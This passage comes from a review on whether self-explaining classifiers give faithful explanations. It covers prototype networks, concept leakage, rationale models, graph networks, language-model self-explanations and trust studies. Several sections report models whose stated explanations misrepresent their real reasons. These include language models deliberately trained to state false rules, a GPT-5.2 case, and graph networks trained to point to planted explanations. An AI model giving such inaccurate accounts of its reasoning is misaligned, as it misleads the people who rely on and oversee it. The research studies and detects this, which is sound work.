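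Vague maps can also make a good classifier appear to rely on irrelevant parts of an image. Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, counted how many of the highlighted regions in bird photographs lay almost entirely on the background. In test photographs, 51.9% of the regions did with ProtoTree's own maps, but only 0.5% did with PRP maps of the same classifier. ProtoTree had therefore relied mostly on the birds, although its own maps suggested that it often relied on the background.

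A map that lands on the bird isn't necessarily faithful, so Xu-Darme and colleagues also deleted the highest-ranked pixels, up to 2% of the image, and measured how much of the similarity score remained. On average, ProtoTree's matches kept 95% of their score when the researchers chose the pixels using ProtoTree's own maps, and 65% when they used PRP. ProtoTree's own maps therefore gave almost no indication of what had produced the match. The differences for ProtoPNet were smaller, perhaps because its photographs were cropped around the bird, so even a poor map would tend to land on it.

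*Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* adopted PRP in 2025, partly because of this comparison. But PRP is a post-hoc method, so the argument that prototype explanations are faithful by construction doesn't apply to it.

### Building the location into the model

Some newer designs try to make the displayed image region as reliable as the score. Carmichael and colleagues calculate exactly which pixels can influence each cell and display those pixels instead of a stretched grid. The displayed region is useful only if it is small, so their model, PixPNet, needs an encoder with a limited receptive field. A field that is too small or too large can reduce accuracy, so they look for sizes in between.

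*Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), from November, describes a classifier that divides an object into parts and compares each part, and each pair of parts, with a prototype. Every comparison uses only the patches of the image that the explanation credits. A part's contribution to a class is

contribution = s · w · (cosine similarity − 1)

where s is a learned scale and w is the share of the object that the part covers. With a positive scale, a perfect match contributes zero and a worse match lowers the total. If a wing covers 30% of a bird, s is 10 and the similarity is 0.8, the wing contributes 10 × 0.3 × (−0.2) = −0.6. The class total is exactly the sum of these contributions, so the explanation can say which region each number came from without a separate mapping method. The user still has to guess what it was about the wing that matched.

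### Two penguins with the same explanation

Even with perfect pictures, a short explanation leaves out most of the scores. Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, illustrate the problem with an invented classifier that has five prototypes and two classes, emperor penguin and royal penguin:

| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Score in photograph A | Score in photograph B |
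|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back and white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal's yellow crests | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |

For photograph A, the emperor's total is 10 + 30 + 7 = 47 and the royal's is 5 + 80 + 30 = 115, so the classifier chooses royal. For photograph B, the emperor's total is 60 + 70 + 7 = 137 and the royal's is still 115, so it chooses emperor. But an explanation that shows only the highest score would show the same thing for both photographs, a royal beak with a score of 8.

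That explanation is true but incomplete for photograph A, where the royal beak supplied 80 of the royal's 115 points. But a user who concluded that a royal beak with a score of 8 makes a bird a royal penguin would be wrong about photograph B. The by-construction argument shows only that all five scores together determine the class.

Real classifiers can also depend little on the concepts ranked as most important. *Beyond Patches* (2025) introduces PCMNet and measures how far its accuracy falls when its top concepts are removed. On birds, accuracy fell 4.9% in a version without the component that extracts a sparse set of concepts, and 55.6% in the version with it. Both versions had nearly the same accuracy before the removal. For the version without the component, an explanation made up of the top concepts would have left out most of what supported its predictions.

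### Listing enough scores to guarantee the class

Soria and colleagues propose adding scores to the list until it is enough to determine the class. An abductive latent explanation is a set of facts about an input's embedding such that every input for which those facts are true gets the same class. "Abductive" is a term from logic for reasons sufficient for a conclusion, and "latent" refers to the embedding space.

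The simplest way to find one is the top-k method. It lists scores from highest to lowest, so each missing score must lie between zero and the lowest score shown. After adding each score, it checks whether another class could win under the worst-case values of the missing scores.

For photograph A, the list starts with the royal beak at 8, so the other four scores could be anything from 0 to 8. In the worst case for the royal penguin, the first three prototypes score 8 and the crests score 0. The emperor then gets 80 + 80 + 56 = 216 and the royal gets 40 + 80 = 120, so one score is not enough. The next highest is the emperor's neck patch at 3, so the remaining scores can't exceed 3. In the worst case, the emperor gets 30 + 30 + 21 = 81 and the royal gets 15 + 80 = 95. The royal wins whatever the remaining scores are, so the explanation is complete with two scores.

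The second score is evidence against the prediction. The user needs to know that the emperor's neck patch matched only weakly, and an explanation that showed only royal prototypes would omit this.

Soria and colleagues trained ProtoPNets on seven datasets, with ten prototypes per class at the start, and calculated how many scores a guarantee needed:

| Dataset | Initial prototypes | Average list | Correct predictions | Wrong predictions |
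|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 100 | 8.8 | 8.8 | None in the sample |
| Stanford Cars | 1,960 | 24.9 | 12.3 | 140.6 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 100 | 41.4 | 36.9 | 61.9 |
| Oxford Pet | 370 | 77.7 | 67.9 | 122.8 |
| CUB200 (birds) | 2,000 | 239.3 | 217.0 | 352.0 |
| Oxford Flowers | 1,020 | 287.7 | 193.6 | 525.5 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 1,000 | 896.6 | 867.6 | 940.8 |

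ProtoPNet explanations usually show about ten prototypes, but guaranteeing the prediction took more than that on average on every dataset except MNIST. These averages don't prove Soria and colleagues' conclusion that nearly all the original explanations are misleading. Correct predictions on Stanford Cars needed an average of 12.3 scores, which a few very long lists could produce even if most lists had fewer than ten.

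On all six datasets where the classifier made mistakes, wrong predictions needed longer lists than correct ones. This makes sense if the mistakes tend to be close calls, because ruling out a strong rival class takes more information. Soria and colleagues suggest using the length as a sign of uncertainty. A program could warn the user when a list is unusually long, without anyone having to read the list. The warning would work better for cars, where lists for mistakes were 11 times as long, than for CIFAR-100, where they were only 8% longer.

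Two other methods use geometry to rule out possibilities, since one measured distance limits the others. If a cell is at distance 1 from a sparrow prototype, and that prototype is at distance 5 from a wren prototype, the cell must be between 4 and 6 from the wren prototype. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the average list from 41.4 items to 8.7. With larger grids, though, the method has to list pairs of cells and prototypes, and the lists become much longer. On the bird dataset, correct predictions needed 671 pairs on average, and wrong ones needed all 98,000 combinations of 49 cells and 2,000 prototypes.

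### A short explanation or a sufficient one

Soria and colleagues accept that explanations with 239 scores are too long for people to read, but they consider this a finding about the classifiers, not a weakness of the method. They think it weakens the claim that prototype networks are interpretable.

However, the lists are long partly because the top-k method's guarantee must hold for every combination of missing scores within the limits, including combinations that no photograph could produce. For example, a real bird may never match the beaks of twenty other species equally well, but the guarantee has to cover that case. Shorter lists might therefore be enough for all real photographs, though this method couldn't prove it.

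The guarantee also applies only from the embedding onward. A top-k list doesn't record where in the photograph each match occurred, so it would not show that a head prototype had matched a stomach. The guarantee can also be valid when the classifier wrongly relies on compression marks.

How much this matters depends on what the user wants to do. A short list may be enough to check whether the classifier noticed anything sensible, but someone who plans to treat the next bird the same way because it has the same beak needs a list sufficient to guarantee the class. A reasonable compromise would be to show the few strongest scores and the best evidence for the runner-up, and state whether these guarantee the class. For the first penguin photograph, that would take only two scores.

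Designers can also build classifiers that need shorter lists. Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond L2*, extended the method in August to models that don't measure similarity by ordinary distance. They included TesNet, PIP-Net (whose scores for each patch add up to 1) and a version of ProtoPNet whose prototypes are bell-shaped distributions instead of points. These are the average lengths with the top-k method:

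| Model | Accuracy on birds | Flowers | Pets | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 83.9% | 199 | 99 | 314 |
| ProtoPNet with distributions | 81.4% | 257 | 63 | 95 |
| ProtoPool | 82.5% | Not trained | Not trained | 67 |
| TesNet | 86.8% | 295 | About 16 | 58 |
| PIP-Net | 82.7% | 135 | 131 | 18 |

On birds, the models' accuracies were within about five points of one another, but ProtoPNet's lists were 17 times as long as PIP-Net's. TesNet was the most accurate and needed far fewer scores than ProtoPNet on birds and pets, though more on flowers. Accuracy is therefore a poor predictor of how long a sufficient explanation will be. The length of PIP-Net's lists also varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 38.

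Soria and colleagues attribute PIP-Net's short lists to its last layer, where most weights are zero and none are negative. Suppose the predicted class uses only two prototypes, with weights of 5 and 4 and scores of 0.9 and 0.8, for a total of 7.7. A rival class uses three others, with weights of 4, 3 and 2. No score can exceed 1, so the rival's total could be as high as 9, and the first two scores don't guarantee the prediction. If the list also shows that the rival's first prototype scored 0.1, the rival's total can't exceed 0.4 + 3 + 2 = 5.4, so three scores are enough to rule it out. In ProtoPNet, nearly every prototype has some weight for every class, so many more scores can affect the result.

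This approach shortened the average list from 131 scores to 30 for pets and from 135 to 103 for flowers. It made the lists for birds longer, because it has to start with every prototype that the predicted class uses, including those that barely matched.

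## Do accuracy and faithfulness come apart in concept, rationale and language models?

A short prototype explanation can mislead because it leaves out most of the scores behind a decision. Some other self-explaining designs pick the class using only a short intermediate output that people can read, such as a list of 20 named attributes or a handful of words. Their explanations can still mislead, because the part of the model that produces this output receives the whole input. If training rewards correct predictions, that part can learn to encode the class in its output in a way that readers don't notice, which raises accuracy but makes the explanation worse.

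### Concept scores that carry extra information

A concept bottleneck model has two networks. The first gives each named concept a score, such as 0.9 for "white belly", and the second predicts the class from the scores. Leakage occurs when the scores carry information that the concepts do not.

Suppose all the wrens and sparrows in a dataset have white bellies. The first network might give "white belly" a score of 0.6 for every wren and 0.9 for every sparrow. Both scores are above 0.5, so the network is right about the concept every time, and the second network can use the difference in scores to separate the two species perfectly. A user would read that the bird is a sparrow because it has a white belly, even though the wrens have white bellies too.

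Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) gave an early demonstration in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They trained a network on handwritten digits, with all 4s and 5s removed, to score two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They then trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only those two scores. Because no image showed a 4 or a 5, the true concept labels would have allowed only guessing, with 50% accuracy, but the second network reached 69%. The first network had finished training before the odd-even task was introduced, so it was not trained to help with that task. Its scores reflected how closely each image resembled a 4 or a 5, and so contained some information about which digit it was.

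Leakage can be much stronger when both networks train together. In another experiment, the correct answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent concepts were true, but the model had only two of them. When those two disagree, which happens half the time, the answer depends on the missing third. A network that used the true values of the two concepts had an AUC of 0.875, the best possible with only those two values. The concept bottleneck model had an AUC of 0.999, so its two scores must also have carried information about the third concept.

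In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) propose a way to measure this. Their main score for a single concept is

CTL = max(0, (I(ĉ, y) − I(c, y)) / H(y))

Here c is the true concept, ĉ is the model's score for it, and y is the class. I is the mutual information, how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, and H(y) is the total uncertainty about the class. In the white-belly example, the true concept gives no information about the species, but the score fully determines it, so CTL is 1, the maximum. A second measure, ICL, does the same for pairs of concepts.

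A cruder check is to replace all the scores with the true values, 0 or 1, and see whether the second network still works. In the bird example, every wren and sparrow would get a 1, and the network could no longer tell them apart. Parisini and colleagues used this check on pairs of models that they had chosen for having nearly the same accuracy:

| Dataset | Model | Accuracy on concepts | Accuracy on classes | Shortfall with true concepts, in points |
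|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy | A | 99.3% | 99.0% | 0.0 |
| TabularToy | B | 99.5% | 99.1% | 30.1 |
| dSprites | A | 99.3% | 96.5% | 0.0 |
| dSprites | B | 99.2% | 96.5% | 13.9 |
| 3dshapes | A | 100% | 100% | 0.0 |
| 3dshapes | B | 100% | 100% | 67.4 |

The shortfall is the difference between the model's accuracy when given the true concepts and that of a classifier trained on them. On 3dshapes, a set of computer-drawn objects, both models predicted every concept and class correctly. But when the researchers replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, model B was right only about a third of the time. In a diagnostic model with this flaw, a doctor who corrected a concept could easily make the diagnosis worse.

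Leakage was usually higher when the list of concepts was incomplete. It was also higher in seven of nine comparisons when the second network was linear but the true relation between concepts and classes was not. Designers choose linear layers so that people can follow them, but the first network can compensate for the simple layer by putting more information into the scores. People can then still read the sum, but its terms no longer have their intended meaning.

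A concept bottleneck model can classify images correctly even when its concept names are meaningless. One such model, VLG-CBM, uses another AI model to mark which training images show each concept. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) replaced all of VLG-CBM's concept names with random text, and the model could still classify images correctly using only one or two concepts. The marking process looked for each concept only in images of the classes assigned to it, so even a meaningless concept revealed the class.

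A low leakage score doesn't prove faithfulness, though. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) calculated CTL for one training run of each of four designs. Three scored between 0.05 and 0.11, and the fourth, ECBM, scored 0.002. ECBM scored so low because it predicts the class from the image and not from its concepts, which also means that the concepts aren't the reasons for its predictions.

### Removing leakage or living with it

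The simplest remedy is to round every concept score to 0 or 1 before passing it to the second network. In the bird example, 0.6 and 0.9 would both become 1. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on datasets whose concepts were uninformative by design. Unrounded scores gave high accuracy, which could only have come from leakage. Rounding reduced accuracy to about 50%, as expected with uninformative concepts.

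Rounding may not be enough if there are many concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues found that a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts could capture a surprising amount of information about the digits. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) therefore arranges concepts in a tree, with a small set at each branching point. According to its analysis, a flat list needs roughly as many random concepts as there are numbers in the embedding to keep the classes separable, and a tree needs that many at every branching point. A tree with 20 branching points would therefore need about 20 times as many random concepts as a flat list to reach the same accuracy.

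Developers can also test for leakage by retraining a model on concept labels shuffled so that they no longer match the images. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) used this test and one other, and found no sign of leakage in its own design but strong leakage in LF-CBM, an earlier design that does not need people to label the concepts.

Removing leakage often lowers accuracy, because a list of concepts rarely contains everything relevant to the task. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) therefore argues that some leakage is desirable. On photographs of 200 bird species, with only 22 concepts available, a model designed to prevent leakage was right 47.6% of the time. A model with the same concepts plus 500 unnamed numbers that could carry any information was right 73.3% of the time. Its concept scores were about as accurate as the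 first model's.

Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage "benign" if it supplies the missing information and leaves the information about each concept in a known place, where a user can correct it. To encourage this, training also gives the second network the true concepts and penalizes any wrong classification it then makes. The resulting model improved when users corrected its concepts. It also seemed to use concepts the same way as the model without leakage. For each species, the two models shared an average of 4.3 of their five most heavily weighted inputs, compared with 4.5 for two copies of the leak-free model and 2.0 for a leaky model without the extra training.

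This is good evidence that a leaky model can still be corrected, but weaker evidence that its explanation is complete. The leaky model was 26 points more accurate, so it was right where the other model was wrong on at least a quarter of the photographs, and the unnamed numbers are the most likely reason. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the named concepts only partly explain such predictions, but argues that a partial explanation is still useful. That seems right if users know that it is partial. This model's last layer is linear, so a program could easily show them how much of each score came from the 22 named concepts and how much from the other 500 numbers.

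### A comma for good reviews

Rationale models can fail in a more extreme way. In these models, a selector reads the whole text and picks a few words, and a predictor classifies the text from those words alone. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) attributes the design's appeal to its guarantee that unselected words contribute nothing to the prediction.

Suppose every film review in a dataset contains at least one comma and one full stop. The selector reads each review and picks a comma if the review is positive or a full stop if it is negative. The predictor soon learns that a comma means "positive", and the two networks together classify the reviews perfectly, but the only explanation the user gets for a positive label is a comma.

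Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) describe this scheme with the two marks reversed in *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization*. Researchers call such failures degeneration. *Unsupervised Selective Rationalization with Noise Injection* (2023) recounts an actual experiment in which researchers gave a selector the class predicted by a classifier that had read the full text. The selector and predictor developed a code in which a full stop meant "positive" and a comma meant "negative".

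The comma gets the best possible score on a sufficiency test. If the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.99 for both the full review and the comma alone, the difference is zero. The selector can also signal the class without punctuation. In an example from *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019), it picks the first word of the text for one class and the last word for the other, so the word's position encodes the class regardless of what the word is.

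The guarantee about unselected words therefore holds for the predictor but not for the whole model. The predictor never received "superb photography" as input, but the selector did and picked the comma because of it.

A comprehensiveness test can miss the problem too. If the review has only one comma and a tester deletes it, the selector can't send its usual signal. The probability may then fall to 0.5, making the comma look essential. Training a separate classifier on the words the selector left out is more revealing. If this classifier can distinguish positive reviews from negative ones, the selection did not contain all the evidence. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* requires rationales to pass this test.

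Chang and colleagues instead add a second, opposing selector. For the class "positive", one selector works on positive reviews and the other on negative ones, and both are trained to pick words that make the predictor classify the review as positive. Every negative review contains a comma, so the second selector can always pick one too, and the predictor learns to ignore commas. But if "superb" appears in 20% of positive reviews and only 1% of negative ones, the second selector can rarely pick it, so the first selector does best by picking words like that.

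### Merlin, Morgana and Arthur

Merlin-Arthur classifiers turn this idea into a guarantee. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (2022) describes a game with three players. Arthur is the classifier and sees only a selected feature, such as a word or a patch of an image. Merlin selects features that help Arthur find the right class, and Morgana selects features that might lead Arthur to the wrong one. Arthur doesn't know who selected the feature and may decline to answer.

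Developers then measure completeness and soundness on test data. Completeness is how often Arthur names the right class with Merlin's features. Soundness is how often Morgana fails to make Arthur name a wrong class. With the comma code, Arthur is always right when Merlin selects the features, so completeness is 100%. But Morgana can pick a comma from any negative review and make Arthur predict "positive", so soundness is 0%.

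If both rates are high, Merlin's features must be informative about the class. Precision measures how informative a feature is. It is the probability that an input has a certain class, given that it contains the selected feature. Suppose half of all reviews are positive. A comma appears in every review, so its precision is 50% and it provides no information. With the frequencies given above, "superb" has a precision of 20/21, or about 95%, and finding it reduces the uncertainty about the class from 1 bit to about 0.28 bits. The theory uses completeness and soundness to calculate a minimum for the average precision of Merlin's features. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025), which applies the same game to concepts instead of pixels, also states that in the ideal case, where the best possible Morgana can almost never mislead the best possible Arthur, Merlin's features determine the class for almost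 all inputs.

This is one of the few cases in which accuracy supports an explanation, but the accuracy is measured against an opponent. Ordinary test accuracy measures only completeness, which the comma code satisfies.

In practice, the guarantee depends on how features cluster together in each class and on how good Morgana is compared with Merlin, since a weak opponent will miss ways to mislead Arthur. A more important limit is that it shows only that the selected feature is real evidence, not that the evidence led Merlin to the answer. Merlin could recognize a bad review from the word "boring" and show Arthur the word "dull". Real evidence can also be a shortcut. In the COVID-19 data, the lettering on the X-rays did predict the diagnosis, so Merlin could select it without giving Morgana a way to mislead Arthur. Showing the lettering would at least help a developer notice the shortcut.

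### Graph networks that point to the wrong nodes

Self-explaining graph networks have the same two-part structure as rationale models. An extractor picks out a subgraph, such as a few atoms of a molecule, and a classifier predicts the class from that subgraph. In *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (2023), Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues tested whether several of these networks were as faithful as their design implied, and found limitations in both the networks and the measures of faithfulness.

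*GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) shows that a classifier can always be right while its explanations omit the nodes that determine the answer. In the simplest example, each graph has many red and blue nodes, one green node and one violet node, and the task is to say whether blue nodes outnumber red ones. The extractor can count the red and blue nodes, then select the violet node as the explanation if blue is ahead and the green node otherwise. The classifier predicts the answer from that node's color. The paper also proves that five published designs can reach the lowest possible error with explanations of this kind, so training does not penalize them.

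They also trained networks to do this deliberately. They planted a useless explanation for each class, for instance background pixels for images of digits and punctuation marks for film reviews, and rewarded the extractor for picking it. These are some of the results:

| Dataset | Design | Normal accuracy | Accuracy with planted explanations | Match with the planted explanation (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
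| Colored nodes | GSAT | 100.0% | 99.1% | 99.7% |
| Digits | GSAT | 94.7% | 93.8% | 93.6% |
| Digits | SMGNN | 89.9% | 95.3% | 94.9% |
| Molecules | GSAT | 80.6% | 79.6% | 95.0% |
| Film reviews | GSAT | 84.0% | 82.6% | 97.2% |

Accuracy hardly changed in most cases, and SMGNN became more accurate on digits. A dishonest lender could use the same method to train a model that relies on a protected attribute, such as race, but whose explanations always point to something else. Azzolin and colleagues found that useless explanations can also arise unintentionally.

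The manipulated networks offer a rare chance to test the tests, because every one of their explanations is known to be unfaithful. Here are the percentages that four measures rejected for SMGNN:

| Dataset | Keep only the subgraph | Remove the subgraph | Remove random edges elsewhere | EST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored nodes | 12 | 20 | 0 | 48 |
| Digits | 88 | 58 | 99 | 100 |
| Molecules | 59 | 5 | 72 | 96 |
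| Film reviews | 8 | 44 | 4 | 54 |

The usual tests fail on the colored nodes. If a tester keeps only the green node, the extractor has nothing else to pick, so the prediction stays the same and the node looks sufficient. Removing edges doesn't change the number of red and blue nodes, so it can't change the prediction. To show that the explanation is unfaithful, a tester would have to keep the green node and add blue ones. The extractor would then switch to violet, and the prediction would flip even though the supposed reason for it was still there.

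Azzolin and colleagues propose a new measure, EST, which keeps the subgraph and allows every kind of change to the rest of the graph. It was much better at detecting bad explanations on digits and molecules, but it still missed about half of them on the other two datasets.

An extractor can also score badly on faithfulness when its explanation is true. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) looks at extractors that find the smallest subgraph sufficient for the class. Suppose a network labels a molecule toxic if it contains any chlorine, and the molecule has three chlorine atoms. One atom is a sufficient explanation, but removing it doesn't change the label because two are left. The paper defines faithfulness as the harmonic mean of sufficiency and necessity, which is zero if either is zero, so this explanation would score zero because it is incomplete. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises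 in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) warns that common measures can have the opposite bias and favor explanations with redundant parts.

### Language models that explain their own answers

A language model can classify a text or a patient's record and explain its answer in ordinary sentences. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) call such explanations post-hoc because the model writes them after making its prediction. Although the same network produces both, an explanation written after the answer cannot have helped cause it.

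If a language model generates its reasoning before its answer, the reasoning becomes part of the computation, because the model uses it as input when producing the answer. But the original question is also input, so the answer need not depend on the reasoning. With SENN, by contrast, anyone can recalculate the score from the explanation. A language model that reasons before answering is therefore at most partly a self-explaining classifier, and one that explains its answer afterward isn't one in the strict sense.

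Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, separated accuracy from faithfulness in a controlled experiment. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten facts about each case. Each model learned a hidden rule that used one to four of the facts. A third of the models also learned to state the true rule after answering, a third learned to state a false rule about entirely different facts, and the rest learned no explanation. In one scenario, a model trained to state a false rule might base its decision on whether logging is switched on but give a rule about access to tools.

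Zhong and colleagues kept only models with more than 95% accuracy, so accuracy could not show which ones gave faithful explanations. They then gave another language model ten cases with the answers and asked it to work out the rule and predict the answers to new cases. When explanations were faithful, asking the original model for its reasons worked at least as well as any tool for examining its internal calculations. When explanations were missing or false, tools that measure how sensitive the answer is to each fact improved the predictions by 3 to 5 percentage points, while several more elaborate tools gave no reliable benefit. The researchers deliberately trained models to give the false explanations, so the experiment shows that an accurate model can misreport its reasons but does not measure how often ordinary models do.

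### Predicting a model from its explanations

One way to estimate how informative ordinary explanations are is simulatability gain. An observer sees a model's answer to one question and predicts its answer to a similar one, first without the explanation and then with it. The gain is the difference in accuracy:

gain = accuracy with explanation − accuracy without explanation

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, also divide the gain by the largest improvement possible. If an observer is right 75% of the time without explanations and 82% with them, the gain is 7 points out of a possible 25, so the normalized gain is 28%.

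Researchers tested 18 language models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of questions about topics such as heart disease and income. The two questions in a pair usually described real records that differed in one or two features. Five language models, including some of the 18, were the observers. Explanations helped the observers for all 18 models, with gains of 3.8 to 10.8 points and normalized gains of 11% to 37%.

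An explanation can help observers predict a model's answers without describing how the model reached them. In Rudin's example of a program that predicts rearrest, a false explanation that mentioned race could still help a judge predict the program's answers, because race correlates with the features it uses. Mayne and colleagues partly address this problem by comparing each model's explanations with those of other models that gave the same answers. The models' own explanations helped observers more, even when the other models were stronger, so they probably contain some information about the model itself.

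They also found that 5% to 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five observers predicted the wrong answer after reading them. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve and explained that it preferred not to take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved.

Other tests are less favorable. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, asked a model to classify the sentiment of a text and name the most important word. They hid that word, asked again, and counted the explanation as faithful if the answer changed. Only 12.0% passed. This is a strict test, since a text with several negative words may stay negative without one of them. Even when the researchers chose the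 most influential word themselves, only about 34% passed.

Training on correct answers barely changed the model's faithfulness score, which rose from 12.0% to 12.6%. Training on explanations that named the most influential word raised the score to 30.0%, with no significant change in the model's accuracy in classifying texts.

*NeuroFaith* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2026) instead compared explanations with the models' internal calculations. It used questions with a hidden intermediate step, such as which country the director of the film *Persona* came from. The answer is Sweden, because the director was Ingmar Bergman. An explanation passed if the person it named also appeared in the model's internal calculations. When the answer was correct, 48% to 69% of explanations passed, depending on the model. For the smallest model, explanations of wrong answers passed more often (58%) than explanations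 of right ones (48%). These figures are rough estimates, because the method may miss a name that is there, and finding a name doesn't prove that the model used it.

The less favorable results come from smaller and mostly older models than those Mayne and colleagues tested, and the tests also have different requirements. Dhaini and colleagues found that faithfulness measures for written explanations can disagree substantially, as they do for relevance maps.

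A well-written explanation may also satisfy readers without being faithful. In *LExT*, Shailya, Rajpal and colleagues (2025) rate written medical explanations for plausibility and faithfulness. One model's explanation of why older donors' kidneys can suit young patients scored 0.87 for plausibility and 0.47 for faithfulness. The combined score of 0.61 does not show which of the two was low.

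## Do people trust the right predictions?

A trustworthy classifier is useful only if people rely on it appropriately, which means following its correct predictions and rejecting its wrong ones. A doctor who accepts every diagnosis from a program follows the correct ones but catches no mistakes, so more trust is not always better. Rejecting every diagnosis, however, would mean gaining nothing from the program.

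### Reported trust and behavior

Researchers can ask people how much they trust a model or observe what they do with its predictions, and the results can differ. *Why not both?* (2023) points out that people may rely on a model they don't trust because they lack the background to decide for themselves, and may agree with a model by coincidence.

Yin, Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, asked people for an answer before and after they saw the model's prediction, to separate trust from coincidental agreement. The agreement fraction is the share of final answers that match the model's. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person then adopted the model's answer. If someone first disagrees with the model on 10 of 40 questions, then adopts its answer on four and changes no others, the agreement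 fraction is 34/40, or 85%, but the switch fraction is 4/10, or 40%.

In the first experiment, 1,994 people predicted whether participants in real speed-dating events wanted to see their dates again. Some read that the model had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time on earlier data, and others read nothing about its accuracy. Everyone saw the same predictions from the model. Halfway through, they learned their own score and the model's, which was always 80%.

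Before this feedback, people followed the model more often if they had read that it was 90% or 95% accurate. The stated accuracy accounted for about 6% of the variation in the switch fraction before the feedback and 1.4% after it. A bonus for correct answers made no significant difference. In another experiment, with 1,042 people, the model's accuracy in the first half affected how often people followed it in the second half, regardless of its stated accuracy.

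These experiments show that accuracy increases reliance, and it is sensible to rely more on a model with a better record. They don't show that accuracy makes reliance more appropriate, because neither fraction separates the model's correct predictions from its wrong ones. They also show why a test set that overstates a model's accuracy can do harm, since a high published score can make people follow the same predictions more often.

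### Accuracy against faithfulness

Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, varied both accuracy and faithfulness. Participants labeled 15 tweets as offensive or not, then labeled the same tweets again with help from a classifier that was right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time. Some saw four highlighted words in each tweet as an explanation. These were either random words, in the unfaithful version, or words that alone nearly always led the classifier to the same prediction, in the faithful version.

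The table shows the results for 286 people. The last column shows how often people switched to the wrong answer when their first answer was right and the classifier's was wrong.

| Classifier's accuracy | Explanation | Reported trust | Switched to the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | Faithful | 2.7 | 36% |
| 97% | Random | 2.7 | 17% |
| 97% | None | 3.0 | 6% |
| 76% | Faithful | 2.6 | 12% |
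| 76% | Random | 2.2 | 13% |
| 76% | None | 2.6 | 11% |
| 3% | Faithful | 1.9 | 7% |
| 3% | Random | 2.0 | 7% |
| 3% | None | 2.0 | 9% |

Accuracy affected reported trust more than explanations did, and explanations never increased reported trust. With the most accurate classifier, people who saw no explanation reported the most trust, but people who saw faithful explanations were six times as likely to follow its mistakes. The sixfold difference comes from few decisions, because each group had about 32 people and each person had at most about one chance to follow a mistake by that classifier. Papenmeier and colleagues call their behavioral results ambiguous.

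The classifier with 3% accuracy always gave the opposite answer to the one with 97% accuracy, so it was just as predictable. Anyone who noticed this could have reversed its answers and been right 97% of the time. But people rated it as much less predictable, so they seem to have judged predictability partly by how often the classifier was right.

### Do people catch a clear model's mistakes?

Showing people all the workings of a simple, accurate model can make them worse at noticing its errors. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a linear regression. The model used either two features or eight, and people saw either the weight of each feature or only the predicted price. The visible weights were a completely faithful explanation, because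 anyone could recalculate the price from them. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions.

People who saw the two-feature model's weights were best at guessing what it would predict. But on ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box followed theirs. Following the two-feature model would have made their estimates more accurate.

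Participants also priced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its estimate was far too high. Participants' estimates were too high as well, but surprisingly, those who could see the model's weights corrected it less than those who couldn't. The same thing happened in a second experiment with 750 new participants and prices closer to the American median.

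In the third experiment, people estimated each price before they saw the model. This allowed the researchers to calculate the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves toward the model's prediction:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

If someone first estimates $800,000, the model predicts $1,200,000 and the person's final estimate is $900,000, the weight they gave the prediction is 100,000/400,000 = 0.25. This weight was about the same for the clear two-feature model and the eight-feature black box. However, people who saw a clear model corrected its mistakes better than people in the earlier experiments did, perhaps because they had looked at the apartment before the model's feature weights.

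Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that people who were busy with the weights overlooked the three bathrooms because they had too much information to take in. The fourth experiment supported this idea. When a note pointed out that an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of the clear model essentially disappeared. If information overload is the cause, a better presentation could solve the problem without any change to the model.

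### What newer studies add

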